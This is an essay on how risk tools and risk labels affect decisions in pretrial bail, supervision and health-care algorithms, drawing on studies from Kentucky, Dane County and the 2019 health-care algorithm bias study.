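The wording of a numerical estimate can also affect decisions. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than when they read "20% likely", although the risk is the same. The proposed explanation is that people can picture twenty patients more easily than a percentage.

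People may also judge a number by whether it supports the decision they favor. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, asked mock jurors whether to confine a sexual offender after his prison sentence. Those who chose confinement thought much better of the risk assessment when it indicated a high risk than when it indicated a low one, though its substance was the same. *‘He seems odd’ (2021)* notes that both mock and actual jurors had given little weight to statistical estimates in such cases.

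Clinicians who use risk tools every day are more favorable to numbers. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* reports clinicians' views on a tool that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. Eleven of them (73%) preferred a percentage to a label, and criticisms of labels included that they were misleading and outdated. The clinicians also wanted clearer guidance on interpreting the percentage and worried that colleagues would rely on it too heavily. A percentage with guidance on when to worry is similar to a category shown with its number.

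Most of these experiments used invented cases, and the answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed or kept in a hospital. They give good reason to think that a bare label misleads people about the size of a risk, but the evidence that a bare number leads to better decisions is limited.

### How many digits the data support

Forensic evaluators have a serious reason for avoiding percentages. According to *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, many believe that research doesn't support specific numbers and that their apparent precision may mislead judges and juries.

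Small samples do limit how precise an estimate can be. If 30 of 100 people in a high tier had the event, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 39%. A tool that reported 30.4% for one of them and 31.2% for another would be ranking them on noise. With 150 people in each half of the medium tier, the intervals are roughly 4% to 14% for the lower half and 14% to 28% for the upper half, so the split probably reflects a real difference. The threshold of 16.7% lies inside the upper half's interval, so the gain of 39 isn't certain. Acting on the upper half is still the better choice, because the best estimate of its risk is 21%, which is above the threshold.

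The choice of model adds uncertainty to a score beyond sampling error. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts? (2026)* describes a field experiment in college admissions that used two equally plausible models. The models could give the same applicant different scores, and chance determined which score an admissions officer saw. Under both models, applicants with higher scores were admitted at higher rates. When an applicant's two scores differ, the difference comes from the choice of model and gives the officer no information about the applicant.

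This supports rounding, or printing a range, more than it supports using three tiers. Merging groups whose risks are indistinguishable, as the PSA does with people who have 3 or 4 points toward missing court, loses little information, but merging people at 9% risk with people at 21% loses a good deal.

Miscalibration does more damage than unneeded decimal places, because the threshold formula uses the stated risk without correcting it. In the earlier example's county where the event is a third as common, suppose an official acts on the 100 people in the high tier because their stated risk of 30% exceeds the 16.7% threshold. This prevents a loss of 60 at a cost of 100. An official given only the label "high" would have made the same mistake.

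### When only a coarse message is believable

The argument for fine estimates assumes that whoever reports the risk does so honestly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an informed person who reports to a decision-maker with different goals. They find that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the informed person in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

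A simple version of their model shows why. A pretrial officer knows a defendant's risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge picks a severity on the same scale and wants it to equal the risk. The officer wants the severity to be 0.1 higher than the risk, and the judge cannot check the officer's report. If the judge believed exact figures, an officer who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The judge would come to expect this and discount the figure, and the officer would inflate it further.

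Two categories, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", avoid the spiral. The judge responds to each with a severity equal to its midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. An officer whose defendant has a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a severity of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The officer prefers 0.15 for any lower risk and 0.65 for any higher risk, and so does best by reporting the true category.

Three categories don't fit on a scale of length 1 here, because in this version each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the disagreement, or 0.4. If the officer wants only 0.05 more than the judge, the required increase falls to 0.2 and three categories fit. At a disagreement of 0.25 or more, the judge can learn nothing from the officer. With no disagreement, the officer can report the number itself.

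How far this applies to a risk tool depends on whether anyone can check the output. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes "cheap talk", in which a person can say anything without penalty, from settings in which a person can withhold information but cannot lie. A clinician's overall impression of a patient is close to cheap talk. The PSA is closer to the second kind because it uses existing records and published weights, so a defense lawyer can redo the sum. Tools that rely on interviews fall in between. The Virginia officers, for example, disagreed about whether untaxed work counts as a job.

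Even under cheap talk, coarse categories are second-best. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before either side knows the facts, both prefer the equilibrium with the most categories. A court that distrusts its officers' numbers could settle for two or three broad labels, or it could make the scoring easy to check and ask for the number.

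## The case against letting a risk category trigger restrictions

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform organization, helped spread risk tools through the courts but turned against them in 2020. *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) attributes the institute's reversal to a stronger commitment to racial equity and to research on how little the tools can do. Supporters of fixed categories and of graded estimates disagree about how to report risk, but both treat a high enough risk as grounds for restricting a person. The institute and other critics reject that reasoning. A judge who knows that 30% of people like the defendant miss court still doesn't know whether supervision would prevent a missed appearance, or whether the defendant has done anything to deserve supervision.

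### Predicting an event and preventing it

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) assume that courts want to lower the risk of crime and missed hearings, not only forecast it. They add that a factor can predict an event without causing it, so an accurate forecast doesn't show which response would help. They conclude that courts need evidence about how well each response works, ideally from experiments that assign responses at random and compare the results.

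For example, heavy policing can cause both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts re-arrest, so a tool may list it as a problem to treat. But treating the resentment doesn't change the policing, so the arrests continue.

A forecast can also mislead because it includes the effects of what institutions already do. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital withheld intensive care because of the low score, these patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

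In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the value of acting on the high tier depends on what the response does. With a cost of 1 per response and a loss of 6 per event, acting on that tier gained 80 if the response prevented every event. If it prevents only a quarter of the 30 events, it saves 45 and costs 100, for a net result of −55. The threshold probability rises from 16.7% to 66.7%, far above the risk in any tier. Even with the better model, whose top 100 people include 60 who would have the event, acting on those 100 saves 90 and costs 100. If the response also causes the event in 5% of the 70 people in the original high tier who would otherwise never have had it, for instance because they lose their jobs, the net result for that tier falls to −76.

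Forecasts can still be useful when a response prevents the same share of events at every level of risk, because ranking people by risk then also ranks them by benefit. Some economists argue that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast of rain is all anyone needs. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem of this kind. A student may have a high risk of dropping out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring would help that student less than one who is failing classes.

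Testing responses is slow, and some people object to putting vulnerable defendants in a control group. Barabas and colleagues answer that medicine faces the same difficulty and still requires trials before a new drug goes on sale. By contrast, a survey they cite found that only 16% of criminal justice interventions were backed by randomized experiments.

### What the name of a category measures

"High risk" is an incomplete phrase, and the name of a tool often completes it wrongly. Developers need an outcome that appears in their records, and it may differ from the one that the institution cares about. Wang and colleagues set the two side by side for eight tools, including these:

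| Tool | What it is supposed to predict | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as being at high risk of suicide |
| Optum's ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs |

In the Allegheny case, the agency's conduct affects the outcome the tool predicts. A high score brings more scrutiny, which makes officials more likely to remove the child, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction.

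Pretrial tools have a similar problem. Courts originally set bail to stop people from fleeing prosecution, but the tools count every missed hearing, whether the defendant left the state or couldn't find child care. According to the Pretrial Justice Institute, only 3% of released people with felony charges fail to appear and are still missing after a year. A judge who reads "high risk of failure to appear" and assumes the defendant will flee will usually be wrong.

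The word "high" also covers very different rates. In figures the institute collected, 4.6% of people in the highest tier of the federal pretrial tool missed court, compared with 7.5% of people in the lowest tier of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky. Virginia's revised matrix recommends detention for everyone in its top tier, even people charged with a nonviolent misdemeanor, although only 37.1% of people in that tier had a pretrial failure of any kind.

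Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose a set of questions for checking whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. A useful test for a category is to replace its name with the outcome in the data. For example, "likely to be maltreated" might become "likely to be placed in foster care", which would raise different questions.

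### The health-care algorithm of 2019

The best-documented case of a misnamed risk comes from American health care, where patients with high scores received help instead of restrictions. Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients.

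*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The study didn't name the product, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, but Wang and colleagues identify it as ImpactPro.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment in the program. For patients above the 55th, it sent information to their doctors and asked whether the program would help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

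The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and its predictions of the next year's medical costs were well calibrated. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as poor access to transportation, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Because the hospital spent less on equally sick Black patients, they had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same cutoff.

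The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the upper cut point with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut point from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure overstates what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm had to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict active chronic conditions, 26.7% of its top group were Black, compared with 14.1% for one they trained in the same way to predict costs.

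Doctors' judgment corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

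A developer can sometimes correct a misnamed category by changing what the model predicts. This is harder in criminal justice, where records cover only the crimes that police and courts know about. The correction also doesn't answer the objection about responses. For example, health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from care management, and measuring sickness better doesn't test that assumption.

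Progress since 2019 has been uneven. Medical societies have begun to remove race from clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how an American Thoracic Society panel did so in 2023 for interpreting lung tests. But removing race would not have helped with the 2019 algorithm, which already left it out. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that health systems still lack an agreed quantitative method for routinely checking their models for bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) finds few substantial efforts to address bias in the health data themselves and proposes a new measure for detecting it.

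### Two arguments for withdrawing the tools

The Pretrial Justice Institute reaches its conclusion from four premises:

1. The proper reasons for restricting someone before trial are to prevent flight and to protect the public from danger.
2. The tools mostly predict any missed hearing or any arrest, which are much broader outcomes, and they don't predict them well.
3. No research connects particular scores with conditions that improve court appearance or safety.
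4. The records behind the scores reflect unequal policing and prosecution, so the scores pass that inequality on.

Therefore, courts should stop using the tools.

Many tools add points if a defendant has a charge pending at the time of a new arrest, so racial differences in how long cases last can affect scores. In a San Francisco study that the institute cites, cases took an average of 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. A Black defendant is therefore more likely to still have a charge pending if arrested again.

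The institute also cites a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City. Among those who had no new arrest, a hypothetical high-risk tier would have included 23% of Black defendants, 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants. This gap alone doesn't prove the scores were wrong, because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a calibrated tool can't give groups with different base rates equal rates of this kind of error. But no one can tell from arrest records how much of the difference in base rates comes from people's behavior and how much from policing.

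The premise about conditions is the strongest of the four, but it applies well beyond risk tools. If nobody has shown that drug testing or electronic monitoring works, a judge who orders either without a score has no better grounds than one who follows a matrix. The institute accepts this, and argues that supervision would almost disappear if courts had to prove each condition effective before imposing it.

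Wang and colleagues make a broader argument about "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and deciding about the person on that basis:

1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
2. Seven problems, including the gap between prediction and intervention and the choice of the wrong outcome, undermine those promises and have no purely technical solution.
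3. People who exercise power over others owe them a justification.

Developers of AI decision-support tools and the institutions that use them should have to show that the tools aren't harmful, instead of leaving critics to prove that they are.

The evidence for the seven problems comes from eight widely used or especially consequential systems, which the researchers picked from 47 candidates. They report evidence of every problem in every system, but much of it is partial or circumstantial, including all seven findings for Velogica, a life insurance tool. The researchers partly blame developers' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more information, but it doesn't establish that a tool fails.

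Wang and colleagues called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their February 2023 draft, and in the abstract of the 2024 version they write that the systems fail "on their own terms". Both versions allow for exceptions. The researchers would ask for a stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when the person can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than offers an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who wants a vacation would need much less justification than a court that detains people.

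### What could replace a risk category

One alternative is to sort people by what they need. If the category is "has no way to get to court," officials can offer a ride and check whether it solves the problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people, from all three tiers, say they have no transportation, and 20 of them would miss a hearing. If offering them all rides costs 0.2 per person and prevents half of the missed hearings, it saves 60 and costs 20, for a net gain of 40. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a cheap response to a known obstacle can do more good than an expensive response to a high score.

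Need categories can also be harmful, because officials can turn them into restrictions. Barabas and colleagues mention a needs score, intended for probation decisions, that judges cited in sentencing. A court that records that someone "needs drug treatment" can easily make treatment compulsory and jail people who miss a session. Keeping treatment voluntary avoids this.

Child welfare has moved some way in this direction. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that criticism of tools for predicting maltreatment, where mistakes do serious harm, prompted a shift toward lower-risk systems meant for prevention. If a family's high score comes from poverty, material help may address the cause, while an investigation may not.

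The Pretrial Justice Institute wants to narrowly limit who is eligible for detention and give each of those people a full hearing. A hearing lets the defendant contest the facts and makes the state explain why this person must be in jail. The institute says a risk score should never decide whether someone is detained. Yet in its 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a pretrial tool reported using it to decide between release and detention.

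Wang and colleagues also defend some categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. Age served as a rough prediction of who might die. But health workers went early partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, which a risk score would not take into account. The categories were simple enough for the public to debate, and people could work out when their turn would come. For other scarce goods, such as college places, the researchers suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that lotteries suit bail.

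### People still sort without a tool

When a court drops its tool, its judges go back to the private judgments that matrices are meant to make consistent. Nobody can test a judge's unstated cut point on 1,000 past cases. The Pretrial Justice Institute concedes that officials who weigh a tool's factors by intuition will reproduce the same bias "in a less transparent manner".

Research on COMPAS gives some support to each side. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which suggests that courts would lose little accuracy by dropping it. But the same study found that a two-input formula did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs. A formula that simple would treat like cases alike, and a defendant could check it by hand.

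The critics' proposals partly share this problem, since a limit on who is eligible for detention is itself a category. If lawmakers define that category by the charge, it will depend on decisions by police and prosecutors that the institute also considers biased. In a Wisconsin study the institute cites, prosecutors were 25% more likely to drop or reduce the most serious charge against white defendants than against Black defendants.

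## Pretrial release: do labels change decisions, and do the attached conditions help?

Kentucky is an unusually good place to test whether judges respond to risk labels and the advice attached to them, because in 2011 the state changed what it advised judges to do with a risk level without changing how it calculated the level.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From March 2011 to mid-2013, the formula was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The officer could mention the risk level, but not the score. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes.

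A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. A judge who still wanted money bail had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of the roughly 131,000 cases in Albright's study were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the law covered scores below 14.

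### Separating the recommendation from the label

Albright's first design, differences-in-differences, compares the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. A general shift toward leniency would affect both groups, so subtracting one change from the other removes it. By this measure, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31%. (An earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, gives a range of 10 to 15 points.) The share rose at every score from 0 to 13. The increase was about 15 points from a starting rate of 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and about 10 points from 18% for those with a score of 13.

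The second design looks only at defendants near the line between moderate and high. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely than those just above it to avoid money bail. The recommendation can't be credited with the whole gap, because two other things also change at the line. The officer says "moderate" instead of "high", and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction is about 40% on one side and 60% on the other. Before the law, when nobody had a recommendation, there was already a gap of 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 points after rounding. Albright calls this method differences-in-discontinuities. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

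Because the law required judges to consider risk levels, some may have started hearing the levels only after it took effect. If so, part of the 6.2 points comes from the label. To estimate how many judges already heard the levels, Albright uses the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The "low" label had an effect of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label affects every judge who hears it equally, judges were using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

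These estimates are less certain than they look, because the data from before the law cover less than three months. Albright also checks the result on people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk points. Judges learn nothing new about these people from the label "low", but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

The 9.9-point gap is also evidence about labels. Defendants on either side of the low-moderate line had nearly the same score and the same recommendation, but judges treated those called "low" more leniently. Between scores of 6 and 13, though, judges' leniency barely varied. Albright suggests that judges, who never saw the points, couldn't easily tell a 6 from a 13 during a short phone call. Critics of categories object to this loss of information.

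### Who takes the blame

A recommendation based entirely on the risk level gives no new information about the defendant to a judge who already knows the level. Albright therefore proposes that the recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if that person misses court or is arrested again. A judge who requires money bail takes no blame for misconduct, because being strict then looks right, but suffers some damage to their reputation if the defendant stays in jail.

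Suppose the judge's loss is 1 from a detention and 5 from a visible mistake, and that money bail leads to detention half the time. Demanding money then has an average loss of 0.5, while release has an average loss of 5 times the chance of misconduct, so the judge demands money whenever that chance is above 10%. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame for a mistake, from 5 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk, the average for the medium tier in the earlier example of 1,000 people, is now released without paying, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

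McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop a related theory in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. As Albright describes it, in their model a recommendation can change what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe. When lawmakers and judges disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, a recommendation may bring judges' incentives closer to the lawmakers' goals.

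The same mechanism could make judges harsher. If a tool recommends detention, a judge who releases the person is more exposed to blame than one who had no recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before an election, judges facing reelection become much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions return to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates change little. This pattern is hard to explain if judges use recommendations only as information, because an approaching election doesn't make defendants more dangerous.

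Kentucky's data fit the blame explanation but can't prove it. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy. The law also made money bail slightly harder to impose, since judges now had to give a reason. Either would make decisions more lenient even if the predictions stayed the same.

The 2024 version of the paper also reports that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, possibly expecting it to give them less political cover. The main text of the 2025 version omits this analysis, so the finding deserves less weight than the overall effect. If it is right, the same rule widened a racial gap because judges in different places followed it to different degrees.

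### Fifteen points or four

Stevenson (2018) studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and judged its effects much less favorably. The share of defendants released from jail rose by only 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies count different things. Albright counts decisions not to require money, while Stevenson's 4 points refer to people who left jail. Many defendants can pay their bail, so they go home whatever the judge decides. If 15 of every 100 defendants no longer had to pay, and 11 of those 15 would have paid anyway, the number released would rise by 4. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after Kentucky made the assessment mandatory, which is close to Albright's figure.

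The studies also measure the effect against different standards. A 15-point increase from 31% is large compared with what judges did before. But full compliance would have raised the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants to 100%, so the recommendation closed only about a fifth of the gap. Stevenson also found that the effects faded over time as judges went back to their old habits.

Both results can be true. A recommendation can change a judge's decision, but a legislature that wants fewer people in jail can't assume the jail population will fall by a similar amount. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about Kentucky and Virginia. The tools in both states recommended much less incarceration, but judges' decisions to incarcerate barely changed, and judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

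### Four levels of supervision

Suppose a judge does follow the matrix and orders supervision. Valentine and Picard (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision*, tested whether more of it helps. Their study, for the research organization MDRC, covers a large metropolitan area and a sparsely populated county in the western United States. It uses cases that began between January 2017 and June 2019, and it compares four levels:

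- No supervision, which came without court reminders.
- Low intensity, with court reminders and a check-in after each court appearance.
- Medium intensity, which added at least one meeting in person each month.
- High intensity, with at least three such meetings a month.

Both places gave defendants a risk score from 0 to 82 and used matrices that combined the score with the charge. For one type of charge, the matrix recommended low-intensity supervision at a score of 50 and medium at 51. For another, the cutoff was 37. People who score 50 and 51 are likely to be very similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes would probably come from the supervision. Valentine and Picard tested for such a difference with a regression discontinuity, fitting a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and checking whether the two lines met there.

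They combined it with a noninferiority approach to test whether the lighter level does at least as well as the stricter one. Lighter supervision costs the county less and takes less of the defendant's time, so it is the better choice even if its results are only equally good.

The table gives the results for people who left jail before their cases ended. Each cell lists the lighter level first.

| Levels compared | Place | Made every court date | No new arrest within six months |
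|---|---|---|---|
| None and low | Metropolitan area | 67.3% and 66.2% | 80.8% and 83.0% |
| Low and medium | Both | 65.5% and 65.5% | 67.3% and 67.9% |
| Medium and high | Rural county | 59.2% and 61.5% | 47.6% and 52.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Valentine and Picard conclude that the lighter levels were as effective as the stricter ones. That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. All three arrest comparisons slightly favor stricter supervision, with a gap of 4.5 points in the rural county, and these differences may be real even though they may also be due to chance.

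The comparisons are more informative where officials followed the matrix more closely. In the metropolitan area, 59% of people recommended for no supervision were supervised anyway, compared with 87% of those recommended for low-intensity supervision. Crossing the threshold between the two recommendations therefore changed whether about 28 people in 100 were supervised. If supervision had cut the arrest rate among those 28 by 8 percentage points, the full groups would have differed by only about 2 points, which is the difference shown in the table. The comparison of medium with high is a much stronger test because pretrial staff assigned those levels from the matrix, and more than 80% of each group got the level it called for.

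The equal court attendance with and without low-intensity supervision is also surprising, as Valentine and Picard note, because only the supervised group was supposed to receive court reminders, which APPR credits with improving attendance. But so many people in the "no supervision" group were supervised that the result is weak evidence against reminders.

### Supervision levels also changed who got out

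The matrices are meant to set supervision levels, but they also affected whether defendants were released at all. The share released fell from about 87% to 79% at the line between low and medium, and by 14 percentage points at the line between medium and high. Judges who saw a recommendation for stricter supervision were apparently more willing to keep the person in jail, by refusing bail or setting an amount the person couldn't pay.

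This makes the comparison of supervision levels harder to interpret. In the full rural county sample, people just below the cutoff for high-intensity supervision were 10 percentage points less likely to make every court date than people just above it. The difference was no longer significant when Valentine and Picard looked only at people who had been released. The full-sample difference may not mean that intensive supervision works, because the sample includes people in jail, who don't miss court in the same way.

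Restricting the comparison to released people could introduce its own bias. If judges detained the defendants above the line who they thought were most likely to fail, those they released would have been a safer group from the start. That would make intensive supervision look better than it is, yet the comparison still showed no clear advantage for it.

### People far from the cut points

A regression discontinuity measures the effect at the cut point. Where high-intensity supervision starts at a score of 60, the study can show that a defendant who scores 61 would probably do about as well with one meeting a month as with three. Extending this to a defendant who scores 78 would be guesswork, because the matrix assigns three meetings to everyone with a similar score, so there is no comparable group with lighter supervision.

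The design also compares only neighboring levels. Requiring one meeting instead of three may make no difference to someone at the border between two levels, but requiring no contact at all might. Valentine and Picard review earlier studies suggesting that supervision improves court attendance most among high-risk people, and they consider it possible that high-intensity supervision helps people well above the last cut point.

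Still, the three cut points differ in risk. About 19% of people at the first had a new arrest within six months, compared with about 33% at the second and half at the third. Supervision made no clear difference at any of them. A county that wants to keep strict supervision for people with very high scores has some reason to, but it would need evidence about those people that this study doesn't provide.

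### A randomized trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment, whereas the studies from Kentucky and the western counties rely on cut points and changes in the law. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of first hearings came with the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment essentially random. The official at the hearing, called a commissioner, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a release that requires no money.

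PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which the tool seems to have determined the outcome. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date, and the prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

The overall effect on decisions was modest. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved toward the recommendations. Among defendants with an arrest score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the assessment, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

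These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. A new arrest or charge followed in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% of cases without it. The two groups also did not differ significantly in violent offenses, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool neither brought the benefits its supporters hoped for nor caused any harm.

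A sister trial in four Utah counties shows that a recommendation can move judges in either direction. The tool was more lenient than the judges in Utah, whereas in Dane County it was generally stricter than the commissioners. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions in 9,855 Utah cases. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges released about 28% of defendants on those terms if they could see the recommendation and about 20% if they couldn't. Judges who saw the advice still rejected it in most cases.

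### Did the tool make decisions more accurate?

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) ask whether the Dane County recommendations helped commissioners choose correctly between requiring cash and granting a signature bond. They count it as a mistake to require cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or to grant a signature bond to someone who is then arrested.

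Nobody can observe the first kind directly, because nobody sees how a defendant who had to pay would have behaved on a signature bond. The random split still lets the researchers measure how much the tool changes its frequency. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners without the tool give signature bonds to 60 of those 75, and commissioners with it to 58, then unnecessary cash bail rises from 15 cases to 17. The increase would still be 2 if the true number were 70 or 80 instead of 75, so the researchers don't need to know it.

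Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 76% of cases when they saw it and about 70% when they did not. The match rate rose for both types of recommendation, from 43% to 52% for cash bail and from 85% to 89% for a signature bond. Neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common.

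Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions did. The commissioners clearly did better than the tool would have if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since overtaken, and it was also harsher than the commissioners.

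*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) finds that, in another setting, 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This doesn't contradict the Dane County result, since the tools, courts and methods differ. But it is a reason not to treat Dane County as proof that judges generally make better decisions than the tools recommend.

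### Why nothing changed

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the lack of any effect in Dane County. The tool may have sorted people badly there, since released defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail itself may also do very little. The researchers estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail.

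Imai and colleagues name the groups that such an estimate separates. "Safe" defendants avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, and "hopeless" ones are rearrested either way. Bail helps only in "preventable" cases, where it prevents a rearrest, and it causes one in "backlash" cases. An ordinary risk score puts preventable and hopeless defendants together, because both would be rearrested if released without bail.

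Suppose cash bail were imposed on 100 people and prevented an event for five of them. At the earlier costs of 1 per response and 6 per event, bail would cost 100 and save 30. It would be worth its cost only in a group where it prevented an event for more than one person in six, and a risk score doesn't identify such a group.

A trial like this one can also miss an effect. The same commissioners handled both kinds of hearing, so if they learned something about risk from the tool, they could have used it in cases without the assessment. That would have made the two groups of cases look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such changes in decision-makers' behavior can shift an experiment's estimated effect. This is a reason to run trials in more places, including some that assign whole courtrooms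 or judges to the tool. It doesn't make a large hidden benefit likely, since bail that deters one person in twenty leaves little for any tool to improve.

### Consequences for the three views

Kentucky's experience offers some support for fixed categories. A written recommendation changed thousands of decisions because it specified a response, even though the predictions were no better and judges were free to ignore it. If Albright is right about blame, replacing "moderate" with "20%" without a recommendation would have left judges as exposed to it as before, and many would have kept requiring money bail. Nobody has tested this directly, but it gives reason to doubt that accurate numbers alone would change decisions.

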